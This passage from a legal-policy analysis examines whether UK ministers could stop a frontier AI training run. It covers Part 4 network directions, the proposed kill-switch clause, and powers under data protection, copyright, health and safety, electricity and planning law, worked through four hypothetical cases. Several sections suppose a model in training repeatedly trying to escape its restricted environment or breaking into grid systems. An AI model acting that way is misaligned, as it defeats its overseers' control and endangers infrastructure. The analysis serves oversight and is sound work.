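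The Secretary of State can ask or order a regulator to monitor compliance, which in some circumstances includes inspecting the premises. Ofcom's staff could therefore check whether the chips had stopped. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53* (2026) records a separate power to direct regulators, but that would add little here because Ofcom's job under the bill is network security and it has no general authority over AI.

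#### The penalties

A company that ignores a direction faces a penalty of up to £17 million or 10% of its turnover, whichever is higher. For a continuing breach, the maximum is £100,000 a day. The government intends to count only the turnover of the company that received the direction, unless there is a clear reason to include the rest of its group. A British subsidiary of a large American company could therefore face a much smaller penalty than one based on its parent's turnover.

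If the start-up in case A has little revenue and defies a direction for the remaining 70 days, it would owe £24 million, assuming ministers can combine the two maximums. This happens to equal its maximum penalty under the National Security and Investment Act. Leaving the chips idle for those 70 days would cost it £252 million. The daily penalty is less than 3% of the daily cost of stopping.

The government's description of the penalties includes no prison term for defying a direction. Before imposing a penalty, ministers must send the company a notice and consider its reply, which would use up part of the ten weeks. Ministers could probably ask the High Court for an injunction in the meantime. A commercial data centre that rents out chips would be much more likely to obey than the start-up, because it doesn't own the model and needs to stay on good terms with its regulator.

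### Could a direction stop a run that threatens no network?

A minister could not lawfully use Part 4 to stop a training run that does not threaten any network. For example, a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon is a danger to national security, but the danger comes from what its users might learn and does not require any computer system to fail or be breached.

Few frontier runs are that simple, though, and a government lawyer would look for a compromise in three places.

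The most conventional case is theft of the model's weights. A frontier model's weights would be valuable to a hostile state, and an intruder who copied them would have compromised the data centre's security. If ministers had intelligence that hackers were trying to get in, the test would be met, because there would be a threat to a regulated network and a risk to national security. Ministers could order the operator to disconnect the cluster from the internet and move the checkpoints to secure storage. If that wasn't enough, they could order it to stop training, and so stop producing valuable weights, until it had fixed its security.

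However, this argument justifies only a pause. Once the company had repaired its defences, the direction would no longer be necessary and the run could resume. The company would also argue that disconnecting the cluster was less intrusive than stopping the computation, and in case A, where engineers can work in the building, the company may be right.

The model itself might also attack the data centre's systems. Developers increasingly train models by giving them tools and tasks, and a model that escaped its restricted environment would be interfering with the operator's own network. If AISI's tests on day 18 showed the model repeatedly trying to escape, ministers would have a good case for a direction to isolate it, and a fair case for stopping the run if isolation kept failing.

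The hardest argument to make is that ministers could direct a data centre because its customer's model threatens someone else's network. Suppose the day-18 tests show that the model can break into the systems that control the power grid, but it has not tried to leave the data centre. The government's policy paper describes a compromise of "a relevant network and information system", which might mean any such system, including the grid's. On that reading, ministers could direct the data centre. But Narayan told MPs that ministers could direct companies where there was a compromise of "their" system, which suggests that the threatened system must belong to the company receiving the direction.

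Even on the wider reading, ministers would have to show a threat and not merely an ability. The policy paper describes the power as a response to "imminent or live threats", but that is the government's summary, and the Bill's actual test is less demanding than the one for emergency regulations. A court might well accept that the grid was under threat if the company planned to connect the model to the internet the following week, but probably not if the finished model was ten weeks away and nobody had decided how to use it.

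### The August amendments on suppliers

In August 2026 the government tabled amendments that would create another kind of order, the vendor-related direction. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the amendments include a potential ban on buying from risky vendors. The obvious use is to make a power company remove equipment made by a firm under a hostile state's control.

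The trigger is wider than for an ordinary direction because it requires no security compromise. Under the text in the list published by UK Parliament, a direction can prohibit or restrict a company's use of another firm's goods, services or facilities if ministers believe that the use creates, or could create, a danger to national security. The use must be in connection with a network and information system that Part 4 covers.

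Read literally, this could apply to case A. The company uses another firm's chips in a system it operates, and a minister might consider that using them to train this model creates a risk to national security. Under the amendments, the risk need not relate to the company's essential service. A direction could forbid the company from using the chips for the run, and a simple prohibition could take effect immediately.

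A court would probably reject this. The direction has to name the vendor, and ministers must normally consult the vendor before giving it. Those requirements make sense if the chips might contain a back door, but not if the chips work properly and the concern is how their owner uses them. Under the Padfield rule, ministers can't use a power over risky suppliers to control a customer whose supplier poses no risk. The company in case A could also cite the Ahmed judgment, which requires clear words for a serious interference with rights. Still, the power as literally worded is closer to a halt order than anything else the government had tabled by the end of August.

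Ministers would first have to name the company, or a type of company that includes it, in regulations. Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations in advance, though the amendments provide a separate procedure for urgent cases. Ministers could name only companies that the bill regulates or could regulate, or that carry on an essential activity or provide essential goods or services. A developer that rents all its chips might not fall into any of these groups.

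A further amendment would give the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, the same Part 4 powers as the Secretary of State.

### The government's AI clause of October 2026

Until October the bill had no provision written specifically for AI. In his statement on the 12th, Narayan said that the government was considering how to strengthen it against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". His examples were reporting near misses, reducing risks from AI that spread across organisations, and understanding AI incidents properly so that others could learn from them. He presented all of this as part of the bill's existing aim of protecting essential services such as health, energy and drinking water.

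The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent a repeat, and that regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith describes a much more ambitious power, which would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

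Both descriptions could be accurate. Governments often ask Parliament for a broad power in a bill and leave the details to regulations, and a clause meant for investigating incidents could give inspectors a lot of freedom. Inspectors would need information from an American developer to learn why its model helped to disable a British hospital.

Neither account mentions a power to stop training. A power to inspect and test doesn't imply one, because finding out what a model can do is different from forbidding a company to make it. If ministers tried to add a halt order through regulations under the clause, the company would argue that Parliament had given them only a power to investigate. After Ahmed, that argument would have a good chance of succeeding unless the clause expressly allowed orders to stop training.

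The clause could still matter a great deal to a halt order under another law. Ministers need specific evidence to call a run an emergency, to link a danger to the purchase of chips, or to show that a network is under threat. If inspectors could demand the day-20 checkpoint in case A, the government would no longer have to rely on the company's cooperation for this evidence. That power depends on whether the regulations cover unreleased models. Regulations triggered by an incident might not apply until the model had caused one.

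The bill's powers over foreign companies would be hard to enforce against a lab with no British presence. But the large American labs have offices and customers in the UK, and would probably allow a test to avoid losing them. A lab is much more likely to let a foreign government inspect it than to abandon a training run on that government's orders.

### The last-resort powers

Backbenchers proposed the last-resort clause, or "kill switch", as a separate amendment. Sobel tabled it in the Commons as new clause 12, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. Parliament's page for the clause shows that eleven other MPs had signed it by 3 June, including the Conservatives George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne. Clement-Jones tabled a revised version in the Lords with Kidron and the Conservative Baroness Harding.

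In both versions, an AI system must have helped to compromise a relevant network and so created a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, severe and large-scale harm to human life, or significant damage to the country's security, defence or intelligence capabilities.

The two versions differ over which AI systems count, and the difference matters for training.

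| | Part 4 direction | Last-resort powers (Commons) | Last-resort powers (Lords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a compromise have happened? | No, a threat is enough | Yes | Yes |
| What must have caused it? | Anything | An AI system available to many people in the UK or to essential services | An AI system that operates from data centres or is widely deployed |
| How serious must the risk be? | A risk to national security | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
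| Who has duties? | Regulated companies | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and large-scale AI providers |

Under Sobel's version, a model that escaped from a training run and attacked the power grid would not be covered, because its developer had never made it available to anyone. The Lords version probably closes that gap, since a model that acts through tools during training is arguably "operating from" a data centre. Ministers could therefore end the run by shutting down the data centre.

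Neither version would let ministers stop a run before something had gone wrong. Operators of data centres used for training, including the company in case A, would still have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the Secretary of State and hold regular shutdown exercises.

#### How the shutdown would work

The last-resort clause provides that regulations under clause 29(1) of the bill "may" create the power, so it would not exist unless ministers chose to make those regulations. A government memorandum published by UK Parliament describes clause 29(1) as a power to make regulations for managing and reducing the risk of compromises. Ministers might therefore be able to require emergency shutdown equipment even without the last-resort clause, though they would have a weaker legal basis for using such general wording to close a building.

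The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown and try to arrange a debate in each House. Ministers would also publish a report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including systems "described as 'superintelligent AI'".

Sobel told MPs that an operator who received a direction would have an immediate right to go to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the order or award compensation. The text gives that right only when officials use their enforcement powers, such as by closing premises or turning off systems themselves, and not when the Secretary of State first gives the direction. An operator could still seek judicial review of the direction, but that rarely leads to compensation.

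The penalties also have a gap. The Lords version sets a maximum of two years in prison, but only for an operator or AI provider that neglects its preparations. Officials can turn systems off only if they reasonably believe that somebody has committed that offence, is committing it or may be about to. A company that had a working off switch but refused to use it might not be committing the offence. The Lords text also has a numbering error, so the rules on notice and the High Court refer to the wrong subsection. A government that accepted the idea could easily fix these faults, but they would matter in court if Parliament passed the clause unchanged.

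#### The result

Sobel did not push his clause to a vote. According to Vaz's summary, the government won all three votes that day, which were on a digital sovereignty strategy, a register of hostile states and the sharing of information with countries that lack fair trials. Narayan agreed to meet Sobel and Melanie Ward, the Labour MP who had spoken most strongly in support.

In the Lords, the bill went to a Grand Committee, which doesn't hold votes and can change a bill only if nobody objects. Once the government opposed the clause on last-resort powers in September, the committee could not add it to the bill. Peers can vote on such amendments at report stage, which comes next.

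Clement-Jones also tabled a lesser-known clause that would do more about training. It would let AISI set safety standards for frontier AI systems, inspect them and require companies to take remedial action when a system fell short. AISI could act before any attack if a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. The clause lists "suspending or restricting the provision or deployment of the system" as an example of remedial action. It doesn't mention pausing training, but the list is open, and regulations could define a frontier system by the computing power used to train it. If the clause expressly named training, it would come close to the missing power. Under the current draft, the company in case A could argue that a half-trained model has no "provider or operator" yet.

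### Why the government refused, and what supporters answered

In the June debate, Narayan argued that ministers would already have the power they needed. He told MPs that Part 4 would let ministers direct a company to stop using an AI model, and described it as a proportionate backstop that also recognised companies' need for stability.

He was largely right about data centres. The test for a Part 4 direction is easier to meet than the test for the last-resort powers, because it doesn't require a compromise to have already happened or the risk to be catastrophic. A minister who could lawfully use the last-resort powers on a data centre could therefore nearly always have given it a Part 4 direction sooner.

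But his example covers only part of the problem. An order to stop using a model works on a hospital or power company that has installed it, but not on the model's developer, who may not be a regulated company. The last-resort clause would also require operators to install and test a means of shutting down, whereas a Part 4 direction might reach a site that had never practised a shutdown. Shutting down tens of thousands of hot chips safely takes some planning, and a delay of hours could matter in a fast attack.

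Sobel argued that only a handful of data centres would need to spend anything, that some already had the equipment, and that one serious AI attack could cost far more. He did not estimate either cost. The first claim is plausible for the equipment alone, but shutting down a large data centre would also impose costs on every other customer in the building.

Ward compared AI with social media, where governments waited more than a decade and now find it hard to impose rules on products that everybody uses. She also told MPs that Britain could not currently switch off dangerous AI systems. Both this claim and Sobel's remark about a big red button overlook emergency regulations.

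By September the government's main objection was that a British switch would achieve little against models trained or run abroad. ITPro similarly argued that a kill switch solves only half the problem because British firms depend heavily on foreign technology. The switch therefore shouldn't be the only safeguard, but its limits abroad are a poor reason to refuse one for data centres in Britain. Sobel had anticipated the objection in June, arguing that the advantage of having data centres in the UK is that the government can regulate them. If a model on British chips were attacking British hospitals, the government would still need a way to shut it down, even if similar models were running abroad.

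### The four cases

In case A, the start-up runs a 100-megawatt site, so it would be the operator of an essential service and ministers could direct it. They could act on day 20 if they had evidence that hackers were trying to steal the weights or that the model was interfering with the network. The direction could order the company to isolate the cluster and keep the checkpoint where it was, and might also pause the training for as long as the threat lasted. If the company rented its chips instead, the direction would bind the data centre but not the start-up, which could restart abroad from any copy it already had. Ministers could not use Part 4 if there were no threat to a network.

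Case B is easier to enforce because the data centre that rents chips to the foreign lab is in Britain, is regulated and has little stake in the model. If the customer sued for breach of contract, a lawful direction to cut it off would usually give the data centre a defence. Ministers would still need a security compromise or the threat of one. They would have a reasonable case if intelligence showed that the lab was using its access to spy on other customers in the same building. If they objected only to a rival state having so much computing power, the National Security and Investment Act would suit them better.

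In case C, where staff in London train a model on chips abroad, the bill does not cover the staff unless their employer is a regulated company, but it may cover the cloud provider. Google Cloud, for example, serves British customers, so ministers might try to direct it to stop serving a London start-up such as Ineffable Intelligence. They could do so only if there were a threat to a network that the bill covers, and it is doubtful whether a cluster in Iowa that no British essential service uses would count as one. Google DeepMind's researchers could continue training, because a direction to Google's British cloud business would not stop Google from using its own chips in America.

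The bill would not let ministers stop the training in case D, where a foreign lab uses foreign chips, but it would help them limit the damage from the finished model. Ministers could direct British hospitals, banks' data centres and power companies to stop using it, as in Narayan's example. If the October clause is as broad as Smith reports, inspectors could also demand to test the model, and a bad result would at least give the British government evidence to show the US government.

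## Other existing powers: data protection, copyright, workplace safety, electricity and planning

A training run needs data, electricity and a building where people can work safely. British law lets various bodies stop the misuse of each, sometimes within a day. Ministers hold few of these powers, and most of the powers depend on a danger or legal breach that has little to do with what an AI model can do.

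| Power | Who can use it | Earliest effect | Does a challenge suspend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection enforcement notice | The Information Commission | 24 hours if urgent, otherwise after 28 days | Yes, unless the notice is urgent |
| Copyright injunction | The copyright owner, through a court | Within days | Only if a court agrees |
| Workplace prohibition notice | A health and safety inspector | Immediately | Only if a tribunal agrees |
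| Electricity direction | The Secretary of State | After consulting the electricity company | Only if a court agrees |
| National security notice | The Secretary of State, with a senior judge's approval | After consultation and approval | Yes, while the Secretary of State reviews it |
| Temporary stop notice (planning) | The local council | Immediately, for up to 56 days in England | Only if a court agrees |

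### Data protection notices

The Information Commission enforces data protection law. It took over from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 30 September 2026 and kept the same powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it can give a company an enforcement notice if it is satisfied that the company has broken one of the main data protection rules. The notice can ban the company from processing personal data at all, or only for a particular purpose, such as AI training. Processing means doing almost anything with information about an identifiable living person, so it includes training a model on a web page that names somebody.

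In case A, where a UK company is on day 20 of a 90-day run, the regulator could probably find a breach. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reported the regulator's view that current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with the law. Text collected from across the web almost inevitably includes details of people's health, religion or politics, which have extra legal protection. Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that no legal condition for using such details fits model development neatly.

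A notice normally takes effect only after the 28 days allowed for an appeal, and an appeal suspends it until a tribunal decides. In case A, the run would reach day 48 before the notice could bind the company, and an appeal would almost certainly outlast the run. But if the regulator explains why the matter is urgent, the notice can take effect after 24 hours, even during an appeal. Under the 2018 Act, the company could then ask a court to set aside the claim of urgency or allow more time.

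The notice can contain only requirements that the regulator considers appropriate for remedying the breach. The risk that a model will help somebody build a biological weapon isn't a breach of data protection law, so a notice could not lawfully address it. The company can usually remedy a privacy breach by removing the personal data or finding a legal basis for using it, and then carry on training. A ban on processing any personal data would cover payroll records and so stop the company from paying its staff, which a tribunal would almost certainly find excessive.

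Filtering would still take the company time, because ordinary web text is full of names and a careful developer might need weeks to remove them. Ineffable Intelligence may need little web text, so it would have less to remove.

The checkpoint could be a bigger problem for the company. If the weights contain personal data, adjusting them further may count as processing, and filtering the remaining text would not be enough. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes the ICO's warning that models may unintentionally retain personal data. A notice based on that view could require the company to stop using the day-20 checkpoint, which would come much closer to a halt order. The notice would also be much easier to challenge on appeal, because the tribunal can review the regulator's findings of fact as well as the lawfulness of its decision.

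Ministers can't order the regulator to issue a notice. They can extend the list of breaches that justify one, if both Houses of Parliament approve, but only to other breaches of data protection law. A company that ignores a notice faces a penalty of up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The start-up in case A has little revenue, so its maximum penalty would be £17.5 million, which is less than the cost of leaving its chips idle for five days.

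Data protection law has an unusually wide territorial scope. It covers organisations established in the UK wherever their computers are, so in case C a notice could bind a London start-up that trains on chips in Iowa. It also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour.

The case of Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, shows how slowly ICO enforcement works against a company that resists. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting pictures of UK residents from the internet and delete those it had. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. In October 2025, more than three years after the ICO's order, a higher tribunal reversed that ruling and sent the case back.

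### The Meta pause of 2024

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has once persuaded a frontier developer, without a legal order, to suspend part of its training plans. In June 2024, Meta was about to start training its generative AI on posts by UK users of Facebook and Instagram when the ICO asked it to wait. The ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) welcomed Meta's decision to pause and review the plans, and said that users had raised concerns.

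Meta then made it easier for users to object and gave them more time. In September it announced that it would go ahead, using only adults' accounts. Lewis Silkin's *Meta pushes forward using personal data for AI training* explains that Meta relied on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets an organisation use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The pause had lasted about three months, as long as the whole run in case A.

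The regulator neither approved the new plan nor tried to stop it. In its official response of 13 September, it said that Meta was responsible for showing that it complied with the law (ICO, 2024). The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, had complained in July, and the ICO's head of public affairs replied that Meta's changes gave the regulator confidence in its approach (O'Callaghan, 2024).

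Meta stopped using one source of data but could still train on everything else. It released Llama 3.1, its largest model up to then, in July 2024, during the pause. Unlike the start-up in case A, which has no users, Meta also had a strong commercial reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because millions of people in Britain use its services.

The regulator has continued to negotiate with developers since then. In October 2026, after two years of scrutiny, it announced that ten developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to, as Stan reports. An eleventh, xAI, is under formal investigation over its Grok chatbot. The regulator is also asking the government to help with the wider problem of training practices.

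This makes a sudden ban on one developer harder to defend. Much like the Iranian bank in the Bank Mellat case, the company in case A could ask why the regulator was stopping its run after negotiating with ten larger companies that have similar problems. Formal action is also rare. Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* reports that the regulator took "regulatory action" in one of the 25,582 complaints it received in 2024.

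The ICO might be more useful for finding out what a company is doing. Its draft *Data Protection Enforcement Procedural Guidance* (2025) describes inspections, interviews and reports by outside experts. Since February 2026 the ICO has been able to require people to attend interviews. But the Act restricts what it can share with the rest of government.

### Copyright injunctions

Training copies huge numbers of books, articles and pictures, and copying a protected work in the UK without permission normally infringes copyright. The owner can ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop. Chambers explains that the UK exception for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections of works) covers only non-commercial research, so a commercial developer would need a licence or another exception.

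Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in January 2023, alleging that it had trained the model on Getty's pictures without permission. Getty dropped its main copyright claim before the end of the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK, according to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Its claim that Stability had copied its database depended on the same allegation and so failed too, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains. UK copyright law restricts copying in the UK, so Getty could not use it against copying on computers abroad, even though the developer was in London.

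Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the finished model was an "infringing copy", which can itself infringe copyright if someone imports or deals in it. The High Court gave judgment on 4 November 2025 (*Getty Images -v- Stability AI*, 2025). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim because the model's weights were not infringing copies, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). LexBlog suggests that this reasoning may also weaken the view that models contain personal data. Hogan Lovells lists an appeal as pending.

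In case A the chips are in Britain, so a copyright owner could bring the claim that Getty had to drop. Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* notes that the judgment does not settle whether training in the UK infringes copyright. Parliament may change the law before a court decides. Bollans, Llewellyn and Lewis (2025), in *AI Regulation*, set out the four options in the government's December 2024 consultation, which range from requiring a licence in every case to letting developers mine works for any purpose without permission. Chambers still described the issue as unresolved in May 2026.

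Getty waited nearly three years for its judgment, about eleven times the length of the run in case A. A copyright owner who wanted to stop a run would therefore need an interim injunction, which a judge can grant within days to pause the run until trial. Under the usual test from American Cyanamid v Ethicon (1975), the judge asks whether there is a serious issue to try, whether money would be enough to compensate the owner, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. A developer can usually compensate an owner by paying a licence fee, so the application would often fail on the second question.

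The owner must also normally promise to pay the developer's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. In case A that could be £252 million, the assumed cost of idle chips for the rest of the run. Few publishers would take that risk. An injunction would also normally cover only the claimant's works, so the developer could remove them from its data and continue.

Ministers have no special role in this. The Crown owns the copyright in most government documents, so in theory the government could sue as an owner. But it publishes most of them under the Open Government Licence, which allows commercial reuse as long as the user credits the source. A judge would be unlikely to stop case A's run, whose chips cost £324 million over 90 days, because the developer had left out the credits.

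### Workplace prohibition notices

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 lets an inspector issue a prohibition notice to stop an activity that, in the inspector's opinion, involves or will involve "a risk of serious personal injury". The employer need not have broken any rule. The notice can take effect immediately and lasts until the employer has dealt with the risk. The employer can appeal to an employment tribunal, but the notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it. Anyone who defies the notice faces up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

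Inspectors normally use these notices for hazards such as unguarded machines and unsafe scaffolding. Data centres have similar hazards, including high voltages and large batteries that can catch fire. An inspector could shut down a hall with faulty wiring, which would stop any training in it, but the company could resume from its last checkpoint once it had fixed the wiring.

The Act's wording gives some support to counting the danger of the finished model as a risk of serious personal injury. One purpose of the Act is to protect the public from risks created by people at work, and employers have a duty to avoid exposing outsiders to such risks as far as is reasonably practicable. "Personal injury" includes disease, so illness caused by a released virus would qualify.

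The courts have also read "risk" broadly. In R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum (1993), the museum had not maintained its cooling towers properly, and the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease could have escaped into the street. The Court of Appeal held that the possibility of danger was enough, so the prosecution did not have to prove that anybody had breathed the bacteria in. A government lawyer would argue that the model's weights, like those bacteria, can hurt the public if they leave the building.

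The comparison fails at the next step because bacteria can make a passer-by ill without anyone's help, whereas a biological attack also needs a person to obtain the model, use it to make a weapon and release the weapon. In R v Chargot (2008), the House of Lords said that the Act deals with material risks that any reasonable person would recognise and guard against, not trivial or fanciful ones. Specialists disagree widely about the dangers of frontier models, so it is hard to show that an untested model ten weeks from completion poses a material risk.

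Later evidence could also overturn the notice. An inspector closed some stairways on a Chevron oil platform because they looked badly corroded, but later tests showed the metal was strong enough. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the tribunal should take those tests into account. If AISI examined the day-20 checkpoint and found nothing alarming, the company in case A could use the result to overturn a notice issued before the test.

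The argument is much stronger if the model could injure somebody during training. Suppose a developer trains a model by letting it operate robots or laboratory equipment near staff, and it repeatedly overrides the safety limits. An inspector could issue a notice prohibiting that work, and the notice would probably survive an appeal. The same might be true of a model that can break into hospital systems and is about to be connected to the internet. But in both examples the developer could remove the risk by taking away the equipment or the connection, and continue training.

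Ministers can't tell the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, how to enforce the law in a particular case. An individual inspector would have to form the required opinion, and few inspectors know enough about AI to defend it in a tribunal. AISI could advise them.

### Electricity

The site in case A needs 100 megawatts for its chips alone, and cutting off its electricity looks like the simplest way to stop the run. Two Acts let ministers interfere with the supply.

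The Energy Act 1976 lets ministers make orders regulating or prohibiting the production, supply, acquisition or use of electricity. They can do this to conserve energy, and they get wider powers once an Order in Council declares an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies. Edward Heath's government used an earlier Act to impose the three-day week of 1974, which limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week during a miners' dispute.

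In a real electricity shortage, ministers could reasonably restrict AI training before most other uses, because a developer can save a checkpoint and resume when supplies recover, while a hospital can't postpone treatment as easily. An order to do so would probably survive a legal challenge, even if it cost developers a great deal.

Without a shortage, ministers would find it very hard to defend cutting off the site in case A to "conserve energy". The site uses about 0.3% of Great Britain's average electricity demand. If ministers left other sites of the same size alone, a court would soon ask for the real reason.

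The Electricity Act 1989 is slightly more promising. Section 96 lets the Secretary of State direct a company that generates, transmits or supplies electricity to do, or not do, a particular thing. The purpose must be to protect the security of electricity installations or to mitigate the effects of a civil emergency, defined as one that may be likely to disrupt electricity supplies. The Secretary of State must first consult the electricity company, but the section does not require consulting the data centre.

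Suppose again that AISI's day-18 tests show that the model can break into the power grid's control systems. The Secretary of State could direct the network company to disconnect the site, on the ground that the model threatens the security of substations and power stations. This argument is respectable because section 96 covers that danger. Ministers could not make the same argument about a model that might help with biological weapons.

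The company would reply that nobody has attacked the grid and that, as with emergency regulations, keeping the model offline would be enough. It would add that section 96 allows what seems "requisite or expedient", and that the court in Ahmed struck down the Treasury's order despite almost the same wording. The government would probably win if an attack was under way, but more likely than not lose if it had only the test result.

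Disconnection might not stop the run at once, because data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts. Running the chips in case A on diesel would take roughly 650,000 litres a day, or about 18 road tankers. The company could hardly keep that up for ten weeks, and environmental permits usually limit how long backup generators can run. But even a day on diesel would give the company plenty of time to save a checkpoint and copy it abroad.

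### National security notices

Section 252 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Secretary of State give a telecommunications operator in the UK a notice requiring it to take any steps the Secretary of State considers necessary in the interests of national security. The steps must be proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve the notice. The Act defines a telecommunications operator broadly enough to include many data centre companies, since they control systems that carry communications.

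Read literally, this could cover an order to disconnect a cluster, and the Act gives dealing with an emergency as one example of a notice's purpose. But its other examples concern help for the intelligence services, and the Act as a whole is about access to communications and data. A court would probably want much clearer words before it let ministers close down a business whose only connection with telecommunications is having a network. The operator can also ask for a review, and need not comply until the review ends.

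These notices are normally secret, which could make misuse harder to detect. Ministers used an earlier power, in the Telecommunications Act 1984, to collect phone and internet records in bulk, and admitted it only in 2015. In 2016 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal held that the practice had breached the right to privacy until ministers disclosed it.

### Planning enforcement

Planning law controls building work and significant changes in land use. Switching a data centre from hosting websites to training AI models is almost certainly not such a change. The local council could act only if the operator had broken a planning rule, for example by adding generators without permission.

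If it had, a temporary stop notice could ban the offending activity immediately, for up to 56 days in England. One issued on day 20 of case A would last until about day 76. But it would cover only the generators, so the company could continue training on grid power. Councils can also order an end to a lawful use of land, though only in the interests of proper planning. They must pay compensation, and a minister must confirm the order, so the process would take far longer than the run.

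Ministers have more influence before anyone builds the site. They can take over planning applications from councils, and developers of very large data centres can choose to apply to the government directly. In September 2026 the government refused to pause approvals for new data centres, in its reply to Cottle-Hunkin's petition *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS*. A condition requiring AISI to test every model trained at a site would probably fail under Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment (1981), which requires a planning condition to have a planning purpose.

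### Acting for the wrong reason

An order under any of these Acts has a good chance in court when it addresses the harm the Act covers, such as misused data, unsafe work or a threat to the grid. If a privacy breach or an unlicensed generator is only an excuse to stop a dangerous model, a court can quash the order even though the breach is real.

In 1984 Leicester City Council banned a rugby club from a council recreation ground for a year because some of its players had joined a tour of apartheid South Africa. The council had wide powers over the ground, and its opposition to apartheid was respectable. But the House of Lords quashed the ban in Wheeler v Leicester City Council (1985), because the council was using its powers to punish a club that had done nothing unlawful. A council that used planning law against a lawful AI developer would be open to much the same challenge.

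A decision made partly for a lawful purpose can still be unlawful if an improper purpose materially influenced it. In December 1984 the High Court ruled against the Inner London Education Authority for spending public money on a publicity campaign about cuts to its budget. The law allowed the authority to inform the public but not to persuade them. It had wanted to do both, and the judge held that the aim of persuading people had materially influenced its decision.

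A minister who asked a regulator to find a pretext would have trouble hiding it. In judicial review, public bodies must give the court a full and honest account of how they reached a decision, which could include the minister's messages. The regulator must also make up its own mind. In H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing (1970), the court quashed a planning decision because the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister make it.

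Ministers could still lawfully send AISI's evidence to the Information Commission or the Health and Safety Executive and leave the decision to them. If either regulator found a real breach or danger within its own field, its order would probably stand, but only until the company had fixed the problem.

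## Passing an emergency Act in days

If no existing power can stop a training run, ministers could ask Parliament for a new one, and Parliament can pass an Act in a single day. The Act would settle most of the doubts about the existing powers, because ministers would no longer have to present training as an export, a takeover, an emergency or a threat to a network. A court can't quash an Act of Parliament, even if it declares that the Act breaches human rights. The company in case A, on day 20 of its 90-day run, could still challenge the way a minister used the new power.

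### The claim that ministers can regulate quickly

On 25 February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs and peers that "where things are going wrong, we are able to move quickly in regulating" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). He also said he had seen no reason to put AISI on a statutory footing. *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026) reports the two points together, as if the first justified the second.

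Narayan's example was chatbots. The government had found that some of them might fall outside the Online Safety Act, so it used the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced a year earlier, to seek a power to bring them in. Ministers would still need to use that power before anything changed. That may be quick by government standards, but the chatbots were already in public use, and a 90-day training run would have finished long before the rules changed.

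Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, pointed out that three regulators had each said they had no power to block a new AI product. Narayan replied that much of British regulation works by holding companies liable afterwards, while AISI assesses models beforehand. According to Westminster Brief, he has also told MPs that the government is ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use". Training comes before any use, so his claim holds for a training run only if Parliament can pass a new law in time.

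### How Parliament speeds up a bill

A bill normally goes through five stages in each House. The first reading is a formality, and the second is a debate on the bill's purpose. Members then go through the bill clause by clause at committee stage and can amend it further at report stage, before the third reading. The usual gaps between stages, listed in the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*, add up to at least ten weeks, which is all the time left in case A.

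A fast-tracked bill goes through the same stages as any other bill, but without the usual gaps between them. In the Commons, the government proposes a motion that sets a cut-off time for the whole bill, and its majority normally passes it. The Lords are harder to hurry because the government has no built-in majority there. A rule from 1715 forbids taking two stages of a bill on one day, according to the House of Lords Library, and peers must agree to suspend it. A few determined opponents could also delay the bill by talking for hours.

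If Parliament is on holiday, only the government can ask the Speaker to recall the Commons, and the usual notice is 36 to 72 hours, although the rules set no minimum (Hansard Society, *How is Parliament recalled?*, 2024). The Lord Speaker can recall the Lords after consulting the government. During prorogation, the short break between sessions, the King would have to recall Parliament by proclamation. Once Parliament has been dissolved for an election, no Act can pass until the new Parliament meets.

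### The steel Act: one Saturday in April 2025

In April 2025 Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, was about to let the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe run out of raw materials. The government gave about a day's notice in recalling Parliament from its Easter break to sit on Saturday 12 April.

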